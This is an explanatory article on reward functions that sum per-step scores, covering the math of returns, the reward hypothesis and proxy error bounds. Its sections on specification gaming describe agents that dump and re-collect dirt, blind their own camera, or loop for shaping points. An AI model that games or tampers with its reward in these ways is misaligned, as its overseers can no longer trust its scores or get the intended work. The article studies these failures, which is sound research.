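# Objectives that add up a score over time steps, and how they are gamed

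## What it means to score a run by adding up time steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each time step, and its task is to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Engineers have used objectives of this form to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models. The total is convenient to compute and optimise, but it reflects what the designer wanted only if the designer chose the numbers well. An agent can often raise the total in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, for instance by undoing a piece of work so that it can score for doing it again.

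### Agents, states and runs

A time step is one round in which the agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a score. The state is the condition of the world at that moment, including anything from the past that still matters for the future. An action takes the world from one state to the next, often with some randomness. An event is a particular change during that transition, such as a patch of dirt leaving the floor.

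An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives a policy for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. A run is one sequence of time steps from start to finish, and the horizon is the number of steps whose scores count. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, have a natural end, while others, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical reactor, go on indefinitely.

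Write rₜ for the per-step score at step t, counting from zero. The return is the total over the run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a score is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.99 a point that arrives 50 steps from now is worth about 0.61 of a point today, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.005. Discounting also makes it possible to compare policies in a task without end, where a policy that earns one point per step and a policy that earns two would otherwise both have infinite totals. With γ below 1, the first policy's total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99, and the second's is twice that. Because most tasks involve chance, the quantity to maximise is usually the expected return, which is the average total over all the runs a policy might produce.

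The formula leaves open what the per-step score measures. A state score depends on how the world is at that step. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for each patch of floor that is clean now. An event score depends on a change, such as the robot collecting a patch of dirt, which might earn one point each time.

### Why designers add up

A sum lets a computer solve a long problem one step at a time. Suppose a robot has two options at each of 100 steps. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, roughly 10³⁰, and no computer could score them all. When the score is a sum, the computer doesn't need to, because points already earned raise the total of every possible future by the same amount and so don't affect which action is best now. The robot can choose well knowing only the current state and the best total available from each state that could follow.

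The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this into symbols. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s onward. Then

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E means the average over chance. In words, the value of a state is the score for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. When a run has a fixed length, the number of steps left counts as part of the state, and the computation starts at the last step and works backwards. For a floor with five patches, each clean or dirty, there are 32 possible patterns. Leaving aside where the robot stands, a computer has 32 patterns to deal with at each of 100 steps, or 3,200 small comparisons in place of 10³⁰ sequences.

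Designers also like per-step scores because they give feedback before the end. If the robot could earn only a single point, on the last step, and only if the whole floor was clean, a robot that begins by moving at random would almost never earn it. Nearly every run would score zero, so the scores wouldn't distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. A point for each patch distinguishes a run with two collections from a run with none within the first few steps. But per-step scores also leave more room for error, since every intermediate point relies on a guess about what leads to the goal. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

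### From Samuelson to the reward hypothesis

Economists had the discounted sum before computer scientists did. Paul Samuelson set it out in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which economists commonly treat as the foundation of discounted utility theory. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson was instead trying to measure utility, the satisfaction a person draws from income, on a scale that gives the size of differences as well as the ranking. Choices at a single moment yield only the ranking, so Samuelson imagined a person who spreads income over time to maximise total discounted satisfaction. This person weighs a satisfaction U(x) at time t as U(x)e^(−ρt), where ρ is a constant discount rate. An observer can work out the shape of U from how the person spreads the spending.

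Setting γ = e^(−ρ) turns Samuelson's weights into the γᵗ of the return. Samuelson, though, adopted the sum as an assumption that made a measurement possible, and on Fievet's reading he found what it required of a person's mind implausible. He also inferred utilities from behaviour, whereas the designer of an agent chooses the numbers first and gets behaviour from them.

In the 1950s, Bellman made the sum useful for computation with dynamic programming, a method of solving a problem backwards, step by step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites him and later authors for a result on which much of the field rests. In a Markov decision process, a formal setting of states, actions and per-step scores, at least one optimal policy chooses its action from the current state alone, and dynamic programming can find it.

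Richard Sutton made a much broader claim in 2004. His reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman together. According to *Three Dogmas*, it began as a way to organise thinking about goals, and researchers now often presuppose it. But a sum of scores can express a goal only if the goal meets certain conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify in full in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

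### A cleaning robot under two scores

In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a designer who measures a vacuum cleaner's success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later version in *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again. As a better measure, the chapter suggests one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

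A numerical example shows how much the choice matters. A floor has five dirty patches, and a run lasts 100 steps with no discounting (γ = 1). The robot initially needs two steps to reach and collect each patch, so it can finish cleaning the floor at step 10. After that, it needs one step to dump a patch of dirt and one step to collect it again. Under one policy, the robot cleans the floor and then stands still for the remaining 90 steps. Under another, it cleans the floor and then dumps and re-collects a patch until the run ends, collecting dirt 45 more times.

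Under an event score of +1 per collection, the robot that stops earns 5. The robot that loops earns 5 + 90/2 = 50.

Under a state score of +1 per clean patch at the end of each step, both robots earn 25 for the initial clean-up. This is the sum of the number of clean patches at the end of steps 1 to 10, which is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. The robot that then stops has five clean patches for the remaining 90 steps, so it earns 25 + 90 × 5 = 475. The robot that loops has four clean patches after each dump and five after each collection, so it earns 25 + 45 × 4 + 45 × 5 = 430.

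| Policy | +1 per collection | +1 per clean patch per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, then stop | 5 | 475 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect | 50 | 430 |

The loop multiplies the return by ten under the event score but lowers it by 45 points under the state score, one point for each step that ends with a patch dirty.

Working backwards with the Bellman equation gives the same answer for the event score. On a clean floor with one step left, the robot can add at most 0, since it has time to dump dirt but not to collect it. With two steps left it can add 1, with four steps 2, and with 90 steps 45. No policy can beat 50 over the whole run, because every collection takes at least two steps. But the robot can reach 50 while leaving four patches dirty throughout. It collects one patch by step 2 and spends the other 98 steps dumping and re-collecting it, earning 1 + 49 = 50. On the event score, this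 robot ties with the one that cleaned everything first, but on the state score it gets 50 points to the other's 430. Past points have no bearing on future ones, which made the sum easy to solve but also makes the fiftieth collection worth as much as the first.

The state score has a flaw too, because it can give different patterns of cleanliness the same total. *Intelligent Agents* raises this as a puzzle about average cleanliness. Four clean patches for 100 steps make 400 points, and so do five clean patches for 80 steps followed by none for 20. A designer who cares about the difference has to make the score reflect it.

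### Gaming a score, tampering with it, and wanting it

Dirt collected is a proxy objective, which the designer scores in place of the intended objective, a clean floor. Designers don't usually choose a proxy out of carelessness; Russell and Norvig note that weighing the dirt takes less effort than determining how clean a floor is.

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the objective as written while failing the one intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term reward hacking for cases in which the written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A robot that gets stuck in a corner after two patches also fails, but it isn't gaming the objective, because its score is low and the designer can see that something is wrong. The looping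 robot scores 50, so the designer can't detect its failure from the score alone. The paper treats negative side effects as a separate problem. A robot that knocks over a vase because that way is faster may well finish its task, but it damages something the objective left out.

Tampering with the scoring device is a different fault, because it makes the measurement false. When the robot dumps and re-collects dirt, the counter works correctly, since 50 collections did take place. But if the robot earns points for an environment free of messes, as judged through its own camera, it can disable the camera and find no messes. Amodei and colleagues list this case under reward hacking, which they describe as a generalisation of wireheading, the older term for an agent stimulating its own reward signal directly. The boundary is not always sharp. Their robot might also cover a mess with material it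 cannot see through, which leaves the camera intact but corrupts what reaches it. The distinction is still useful because the two faults need different repairs. A tamper-proof counter would still give the looping robot 50 points, and a better formula doesn't help if the robot can blind the sensor that feeds it. *Intelligent Agents* makes a related argument for scoring states of the environment and never the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent scored on its own opinion could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

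None of this requires the agent to want the score, even though the score is called a "reward". In common methods, the agent acts for a number of runs, a separate program adds up the scores, and an update rule adjusts the policy so that actions followed by unusually high returns become more probable. The policy normally receives observations, such as camera images, but not the score. After training, the designer can switch off the scoring without changing how the robot behaves.

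A policy that has learned to dump and re-collect dirt may therefore contain no representation of a total. It may just be a habit of opening the dust bin whenever the floor is clean, strengthened because runs that included it scored higher. A high score in training also doesn't determine what the policy will do elsewhere. Suppose every dirty patch in the training rooms was dark. A robot that goes for dirt and a robot that goes for dark patches would then earn identical returns, so we could not tell from the scores which one training had produced, even though the two would behave differently on a floor with a clean, dark rug.

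Some agents do plainly have the score as a goal. A planning program that compares actions using the Bellman equation, for example, computes the return and picks the action that makes it largest. Language models are a harder case because they have learned about training and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about the score could appear early in training and grow stronger with each update. How often this happens is an empirical question. The looping robot earns the same 50 points whether it loops from habit or by calculation.

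## What a sum over time assumes about preferences and errors

The state score served the cleaning robot's designer better than the event score did, but choosing a different score doesn't always solve the problem. For some goals, no per-step score adds up to what the designer wants. Even when one does, the designer will usually write down a slightly different score, and the sum includes every small error from the whole run.

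### Five conditions on preferences

Decision theorists describe a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, without using scores. For an agent, an outcome is a history, the full record of what it observed and did. Because chance plays a part, the designer also needs preferences between lotteries, such as a 90% chance of a clean floor with a 10% chance of a broken vase. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind match an expected sum of per-step scores exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based their theory of expected utility on them in the 1940s.

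Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, which is different from having no view. *Three Dogmas* (Abel et al.) notes that some philosophers think certain values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. Anyone who writes a per-step score rejects that position.

Transitivity means that a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a designer prefers a quiet robot to a thorough one, a thorough one to a fast one, and a fast one to a quiet one, their preferences aren't transitive, and none of the three robots is best.

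Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. People who dislike risk often violate it. For example, a designer might judge a robot by its average points minus three times the variance, a measure of how spread out the results are. A certain 1 point is then worth 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 points is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the designer prefers the certain point. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, where heads gives the option the designer chose and tails gives 2 points. The certain point becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, worth 0.75, while the gamble becomes a one-quarter chance of 1 and a three-quarter chance of 2, worth about 1.19. The designer now prefers the gamble, so no sum of scores can represent the designer's preferences.

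Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, there is some probability at which the designer is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the outcomes are a clean floor, a dirty floor and a house fire, a designer who would rather have a dirty floor than accept any chance of a fire has no such probability and violates the axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that an objective with a strict limit, of the form "maximise one total while keeping the average of another above a threshold", can violate both independence and continuity.

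These four axioms are enough to assign a number u to every whole history, so that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. They don't yet give a score for each step. A designer could reward the robot at every step by the change in u since the previous step. The rewards would add up to u, but each one might depend on everything the robot had done since the start.

The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways the run might continue after it. The designer prefers A to B by some amount, and the axiom requires that putting t in front of both multiplies that amount by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t alone. In symbols,

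u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Rearranging the terms shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same number whatever the continuation A may be. That number is the per-step score r(t), and so

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Applying the equation at each step in turn produces the return. Under the theorem, the discount can vary from step to step, and a constant discount γ gives the usual formula. The axioms also fix the scores, except that all of them can be multiplied by the same positive number.

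Psychologists have found that people's choices regularly violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but a designer's stated preferences may also violate the axioms, as the risk-averse designer's did.

### A stricter condition for undiscounted sums

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that adding an axiom called additivity to the same four axioms yields a plain sum, with γ = 1. Roughly, additivity means that swapping one past for another leaves the designer's choices between futures unchanged, even when those futures are only one branch of a larger lottery. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences, which is that the designer can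 ignore any part of a run that is already fixed when picking the best remainder.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast additivity with a weaker axiom, memorylessness, under which the past can change how much is at stake between futures but not which futures the designer prefers. Suppose the robot spills oil, and the designer cares half as much about cleanliness from then on. The designer still prefers more clean patches to fewer, so the preferences are memoryless. They aren't additive, because a point after the spill no longer offsets a point on a floor without oil. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that memoryless preferences need two numbers for each step, a score and a multiplier on everything that follows.

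The two papers are closely related. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, their condition on time becomes memorylessness if the multiplier may also exceed 1, and additivity if it is always exactly 1.

A designer who wants a clean floor at every step has preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and the state score represents them. The robot that dumps and re-collects dirt was given a different, badly chosen score, so it isn't a counterexample to the reward hypothesis.

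### Tasks that no per-step score expresses

Suppose a robot switches between a kitchen and a hall after every step, whatever it does. In each room it can sweep or mop. The designer wants one room always swept and the other always mopped, and doesn't mind which is which. Abel and colleagues use an abstract form of this task, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

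No per-step score expresses it. Write K for what the robot earns in the kitchen over the whole run and H for what it earns in the hall, with a subscript for sweeping or mopping. The robot's visits follow a fixed timetable, so the earnings in one room don't depend on what it does in the other. Its four consistent policies then have these returns:

| Kitchen | Hall | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
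| sweep | mop | Kₛ + Hₘ | yes |
| mop | sweep | Kₘ + Hₛ | yes |
| sweep | sweep | Kₛ + Hₛ | no |
| mop | mop | Kₘ + Hₘ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, and if they tie for the maximum, the unacceptable policies must tie with them. A designer who gives one point for sweeping the kitchen and one for mopping the hall gets an acceptable robot, but another robot that is just as good scores zero.

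The task breaks the axiom about time. The designer prefers the robot to mop the hall if it has swept the kitchen, and to sweep the hall if it has mopped the kitchen. What the robot did in the kitchen reverses the designer's preference between two futures, and no multiplier between 0 and 1 can do that. Abel and colleagues give a second example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but the state records only its position.

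They also tested how often such failures occur in small random worlds, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any per-step score made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such score, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became more unlike one another. Real designers don't choose tasks at random, so these shares don't estimate how often a designer's goal will fail in this way, but they are evidence that the kitchen and hall example is not a rare exception.

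The same paper gives a practical test for a small world that the designer fully understands. Its algorithm turns the task into a set of linear inequalities and either finds a suitable score or proves that none exists. The answer applies only to that world. The paper also shows that a task can have a suitable score in each of several worlds while no single score works in all of them. This matters for a robot that has to clean houses its designer has never seen.

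### Writing the past into the state

The usual reply is that the state in these examples is missing information. If the state includes both the robot's room and its last action, the designer can give one point whenever the robot's action differs from its last one. A robot that sweeps the kitchen and mops the hall gets that point on every step after the first, as does a robot that mops the kitchen and sweeps the hall. Robots that use the same action in both rooms never get it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend this kind of repair for goals that depend on the past, and Bowling and colleagues also accept it.

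The reply works for every goal that meets the first four axioms if the state contains the entire history, because the designer can then set the reward at each step to the change in u, as described above. But this leaves the reward hypothesis with little content, since the state now represents what the sum was supposed to represent.

The amount of computation also depends on how much of the past matters. If the computer also records which of the five patches the robot has already collected at least once, the number of patterns rises from 32 to 32 × 32 = 1,024, which a computer handles easily. If the designer's judgement depends on every action in a run of 100 steps, the computer must again consider the roughly 10³⁰ sequences that adding up scores was meant to avoid. Learning also becomes harder, because a robot can improve its behaviour in a state that it meets repeatedly, but no complete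 history recurs within a run. Abel and colleagues restrict their study to scores without memory partly for this reason, and Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a score that depends on the whole history.

Recording past points in the state would only partly fix the problem for the designer who dislikes variance. A per-step score could then reproduce the best behaviour, because the robot could take or avoid risks according to what it had already earned. But the score would not reproduce that designer's ranking of all lotteries, because the ranking violates the independence axiom whatever the state contains.

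There is an easier way to make the hypothesis true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is just to follow one particular policy, the designer can give a reward of +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. But a designer who can do this already knows the right action in every state, and so has little use for an agent that learns by trial and error.

Researchers have therefore studied other ways to state objectives. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that several separate scores can pick out any set of deterministic policies. But in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms and concluded that none was both dominant in what it could express and straightforward to optimise.

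### One price for every event

For a fixed per-step score, a policy's expected return depends only on how often it does each thing. Count the times that a policy takes action a in state s, average over chance, and give a visit at step t the weight γᵗ. Call the result F(s, a). Grouping the terms of the return by state and action, rather than by time, gives

J = Σ r(s, a) · F(s, a)

where J is the expected return and the numbers F(s, a) are the policy's visit counts. The return is linear in these counts, so each extra visit adds the same amount.

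The cleaning robot example shows what this leaves out. The table shows how many steps out of 100 end with each number of clean patches.

| Clean patches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then stop | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 91 | 475 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 47 | 46 | 430 |

The return is the sum of each count multiplied by its number of patches. The order of the steps doesn't affect it, so a floor that is dirty every other step gets the same return as one that is dirty for 45 steps in a row.

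Because the sum is linear, it also fixes how many events of one kind offset an event of another kind. Suppose the designer keeps the event score of +1 per collection and deducts 10 for each broken vase. Ten collections then offset one broken vase, no matter when the vase breaks or how many others do. A robot that made 50 collections by dumping and re-collecting dirt, and broke four vases while doing so, would score 50 − 40 = 10, twice as much as the robot that cleaned the floor and stopped.

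A much larger deduction for breaking a vase still sets an exchange rate between vases and clean floors, and it can make the robot useless. If the deduction is 10,000 points and cleaning the floor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a vase, the expected deduction is 10 points. Cleaning the floor earns only 5, so the robot scores best by standing still. The designer may have meant that no amount of cleaning justifies any risk to a vase, but that preference violates continuity, so no finite deduction can express it.

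The problem is serious in driving, because the designer has to trade progress against crashes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of objectives for autonomous driving, lists combining conflicting aims into one measure among the main difficulties, and adds that the right behaviour varies with region, weather and road type. A fixed weighting of progress against crashes ignores these differences unless the state records them and the score uses them.

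A designer can find the rate at which a driving score trades distance against crashes by working out how often a car can crash and still score as well as a parked one. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. A parked car scores zero, and so, on average, does a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres. A car that crashes once every 200 kilometres averages half a point per kilometre, so it outscores the parked car even though it is far too dangerous to allow on the road. The penalty for a crash would have to be 500,000 points before a car that crashes once every 500,000 kilometres scored no better than a parked one.

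Each number in such a score can look reasonable alone, since 100 points sounds like a heavy penalty next to 1. The designer can see the mistake only by converting the numbers into a rate and comparing it with driving that people would accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published work on autonomous driving. The researchers found flaws in almost all of them and suspect that the same may hold for other tasks. Their evidence concerns the scores as written, where a designer can check the exchange rate before any car has learned from it.

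### How small errors add up

Even a designer with sound preferences will get some of the numbers slightly wrong. Suppose the proxy's per-step score never differs from the true one by more than ε, in any state and for any action. A policy's visit counts always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). The proxy return of any policy therefore differs from its true return by at most

ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 10 points. The maximum is the same for an undiscounted run of 100 steps, since 100 × 0.1 = 10.

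The designer, though, will deploy the policy that scores best on the proxy, and wants to know how much worse it can be than the policy that is truly best. Call the truly best policy T and the proxy's best policy P. On the proxy, T may score up to 10 points below its true return, and P may score up to 10 points above its own. P scores at least as high as T on the proxy, so its true return can fall short of T's by at most the two errors together:

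2ε/(1 − γ)

For the same numbers, the loss is at most 20 points.

An agent can lose almost the full amount. Suppose a robot must permanently choose one of two rooms to work in. The true score is 0.60 points per step in the kitchen and 0.41 in the hall, but the proxy gives 0.50 for the kitchen and 0.51 for the hall. Neither proxy score is off by more than 0.1. The robot picks the hall and loses 0.19 points on every step, for a discounted total of 19 points at γ = 0.99.

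Errors of this kind accumulate because they are systematic. If a sensor reads too high on some visits and too low on others, but is right on average in each state, the errors cancel in the expected return. If a state always receives too many points, every visit adds to the error. Optimisation makes this worse because the agent chooses where to go, and it increasingly visits states that the proxy scores too highly.

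In other cases the same small error does no harm. Under the state score, a robot that has cleaned the floor can stand still and earn 5 points per step, or alternate between four and five clean patches and earn 4.5 on average. If every score is wrong by 0.1 in the direction that most favours the loop, standing still earns 90 × 4.9 = 441 points over the last 90 steps, while the loop earns 45 × 4.1 + 45 × 5.1 = 414. Standing still scores higher because its true advantage is 0.5 points per step, and the errors can reduce that by only 0.2.

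How much a loss of 20 points matters depends on how many points are available. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return at γ = 0.99 is 100 points, so the bound allows a loss of one fifth. At γ = 0.999 the bound and the largest return both rise tenfold, to 200 and 1,000 points, so the proportion stays the same. The loss is much larger by comparison when the thing the designer wants happens only once, because a recurring error can then outweigh it, even in a world with three states.

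The bound is also useful only if ε is small everywhere. When the robot stands on a clean floor, the state score gives 5 points per step and the event score gives 0, so they differ by 5. Over 100 steps, the bound then allows a loss of 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000 points, which is more than twice what any robot could score, so it gives no protection. A designer who compares the two scores only during ordinary cleaning could easily miss this difference.

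### When a proxy cannot mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that causes no damage at all. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy meets that standard. A proxy and a true score are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies as equal when one is truly better.

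Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true value (1 against 2). A proxy that gives 1 point each for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one of the eight possible combinations to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

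That result depends on the robot never acting at random. A robot could instead roll a die, clean the whole house on a six, and otherwise do nothing. On the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, this policy averages about 0.33, and its true value is 0.5. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the die-rolling robot above one that is twice as good, so a proxy that was safe without random policies is hackable with them.

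The die illustrates a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with some probabilities, two scores are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A score that gives every policy the same return is useless as an objective, so no proxy can be simpler than the true score and still be both safe and informative.

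The proof relies on the return being a linear function of a policy's visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the stochastic policies together fill a solid region, because small changes in action probabilities can shift the counts in every direction the world allows. A per-step score is then like a flat board over that region, with the board's height giving the return. With two such boards, some short step from any point inside the region goes up on one and down on the other, unless one board is level or both tilt the same way.

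Two natural ways of narrowing the choice of policies don't help. One is to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, on the grounds that a good learning algorithm won't produce the others. The other is to consider only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues show that each of these sets still contains a small solid region, which is enough for the argument to hold.

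The exceptions are sets with gaps between the policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite world, there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true score. If the true score is gradually changed towards a different one, any two policies must tie before they swap places. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores two policies equally without reversing any pair. Some infinite sets without a solid region also allow unhackable proxies, while others don't. These exceptions are of limited help with common learning methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions by small amounts and so move through a continuous range of policies.

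Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that when a score for a narrow task, such as cleaning a floor, serves as a proxy for everything the people in the house care about, the two will almost never rank all policies alike. They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the true difference and however unlikely the agent is to find those policies. The definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, and training one by accident would not be a concern.

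The strict definition of hackability doesn't measure how much true score can be lost, but the error bound limits that loss. If a proxy is never off by more than 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, it will usually still be hackable, but any two policies it ranks in the wrong order differ by at most 20 true points. A designer needs some measure of the loss because hackability alone doesn't distinguish a slightly inaccurate camera from a score that rewards robots for dumping dirt.

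*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures reward hacking against a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true score under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The cleaning robot illustrates the threshold, if we set aside the correlation requirement. Suppose the base policy is a robot that collects four patches and then stops, which earns 384 points on the state score. The robot that cleans the whole floor before starting its loop scores 430, which is above the threshold. The robot that recycles a single patch and leaves the rest of the floor dirty scores 50, far below the threshold, although the two tie on the event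 score.

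## How counting events rewards undoing and redoing

The cleaning robot that dumps and re-collects dirt has found a loop of actions that returns the world to its earlier state but leaves the robot with a higher score. Such a loop needs an event that earns points, a way to make the event possible again, and a reset that loses fewer points than the event earns. If any of these is missing, the robot does best to clean the floor and stop. Agents have found similar loops in simulators and video games since the 1990s. The designers had usually considered the points the event would earn, but overlooked that it could be reset or how few points the reset would lose.

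### When a loop pays

Suppose the designer keeps the event score of +1 per collection and charges the robot d points each time it dumps a patch of dirt. On a clean floor, the robot can dump dirt now, which costs d, and collect it one step later for 1 point, which the discount reduces to γ. Together the two steps change the return by

γ − d

so the loop gains whenever d is less than γ. The floor is then clean again, and the robot has the same choice as before. If it repeats the loop forever, the gains add up to

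(γ − d)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − d)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.5, this is about 24.6 points. Repeating the loop increases the gain, but whether there is a gain depends only on d and γ.

The table gives the returns for the usual run of 100 steps without discounting, where the threshold is d = 1.

| Charge per dump | Clean, then stop | Clean, then dump and re-collect | Recycle one patch throughout |
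|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | −17.5 | −23.5 |

Too small a penalty for dumping dirt can make the fault harder to see. With no penalty, a robot that recycles a single patch scores the same as one that cleans the whole floor first. A penalty of 0.1 breaks the tie, because fresh dirt is then worth slightly more than dumped dirt. The highest-scoring policy now cleans the floor for ten steps before it starts dumping and re-cleaning dirt, so a designer who watches only those steps will see nothing wrong.

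If the robot has to wait k steps between dumping the dirt and collecting it, the condition becomes d < γᵏ. With a ten-step wait, a penalty of d = 0.4 stops the loop at γ = 0.9, where γ¹⁰ is about 0.35, but not at γ = 0.99, where it is about 0.90. Heavy discounting therefore discourages slow loops, but it also discourages useful work whose reward takes as long to arrive.

Penalizing effort in general doesn't work here. Suppose the designer deducts e points for electricity on every step on which the robot moves, dumps or collects. Each fresh patch takes two working steps and earns 1 point, and so does each turn of the loop. Without discounting, both stop being worthwhile at e = 0.5, so any penalty high enough to end the loop also ends the cleaning. The designer has to penalize dumping itself, which requires having thought of it. The state score needs no such penalty, because the robot already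 loses a point for each step that ends with a patch dirty.

Even a loop that gains points isn't always the best policy, because the agent may have something better to do with the time. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example. A bicycle stands in a row of four places with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can always gain another point by going forward and back before it heads for the goal, so a policy that reaches the goal is never the best one.

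Whether the bicycle loops or rides to the goal depends on the discount factor γ. From the first place in the row, at γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the bicycle rides to the goal. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 points and riding to the goal about 106, so the bicycle stays in the loop. The extra 3 points make each loop a net gain in points in both cases, but an experiment at γ = 0.99 might not reveal this.

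### When the world does the resetting

Some events become possible again without any action by the agent. Suppose the robot has a dust bin it can't open, and dust from an open window dirties one patch every ten steps. The robot can't dump dust, so d is zero and the condition 0 < γᵏ holds however long the dust takes to return. A penalty on dumping would also have no effect.

Rewarding every clean-up can be appropriate. If dust comes in nine times after the first clean-up, the designer wants the robot to remove it each time, and doing so earns the robot 5 + 9 = 14 points. The reward becomes a problem when the robot can affect how often the dust returns. If it can open a second window that lets in as much dust as the first, it can earn 5 + 18 = 23 points, and the floor will be dirty more often. It would also earn more by moving to a dustier room and leaving the others uncleaned.

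Whether the agent waits for the event to recur or does the intended task then depends on which earns more points per step. Both rates depend on the environment's layout and timing as well as on the score.

### Free ways back

In the earliest recorded case, the designers overlooked the need to penalise the agent for undoing its progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, using shaping, which means giving the agent extra points to guide its learning. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that their first score gave the agent points for heading towards the goal and subtracted none for heading away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

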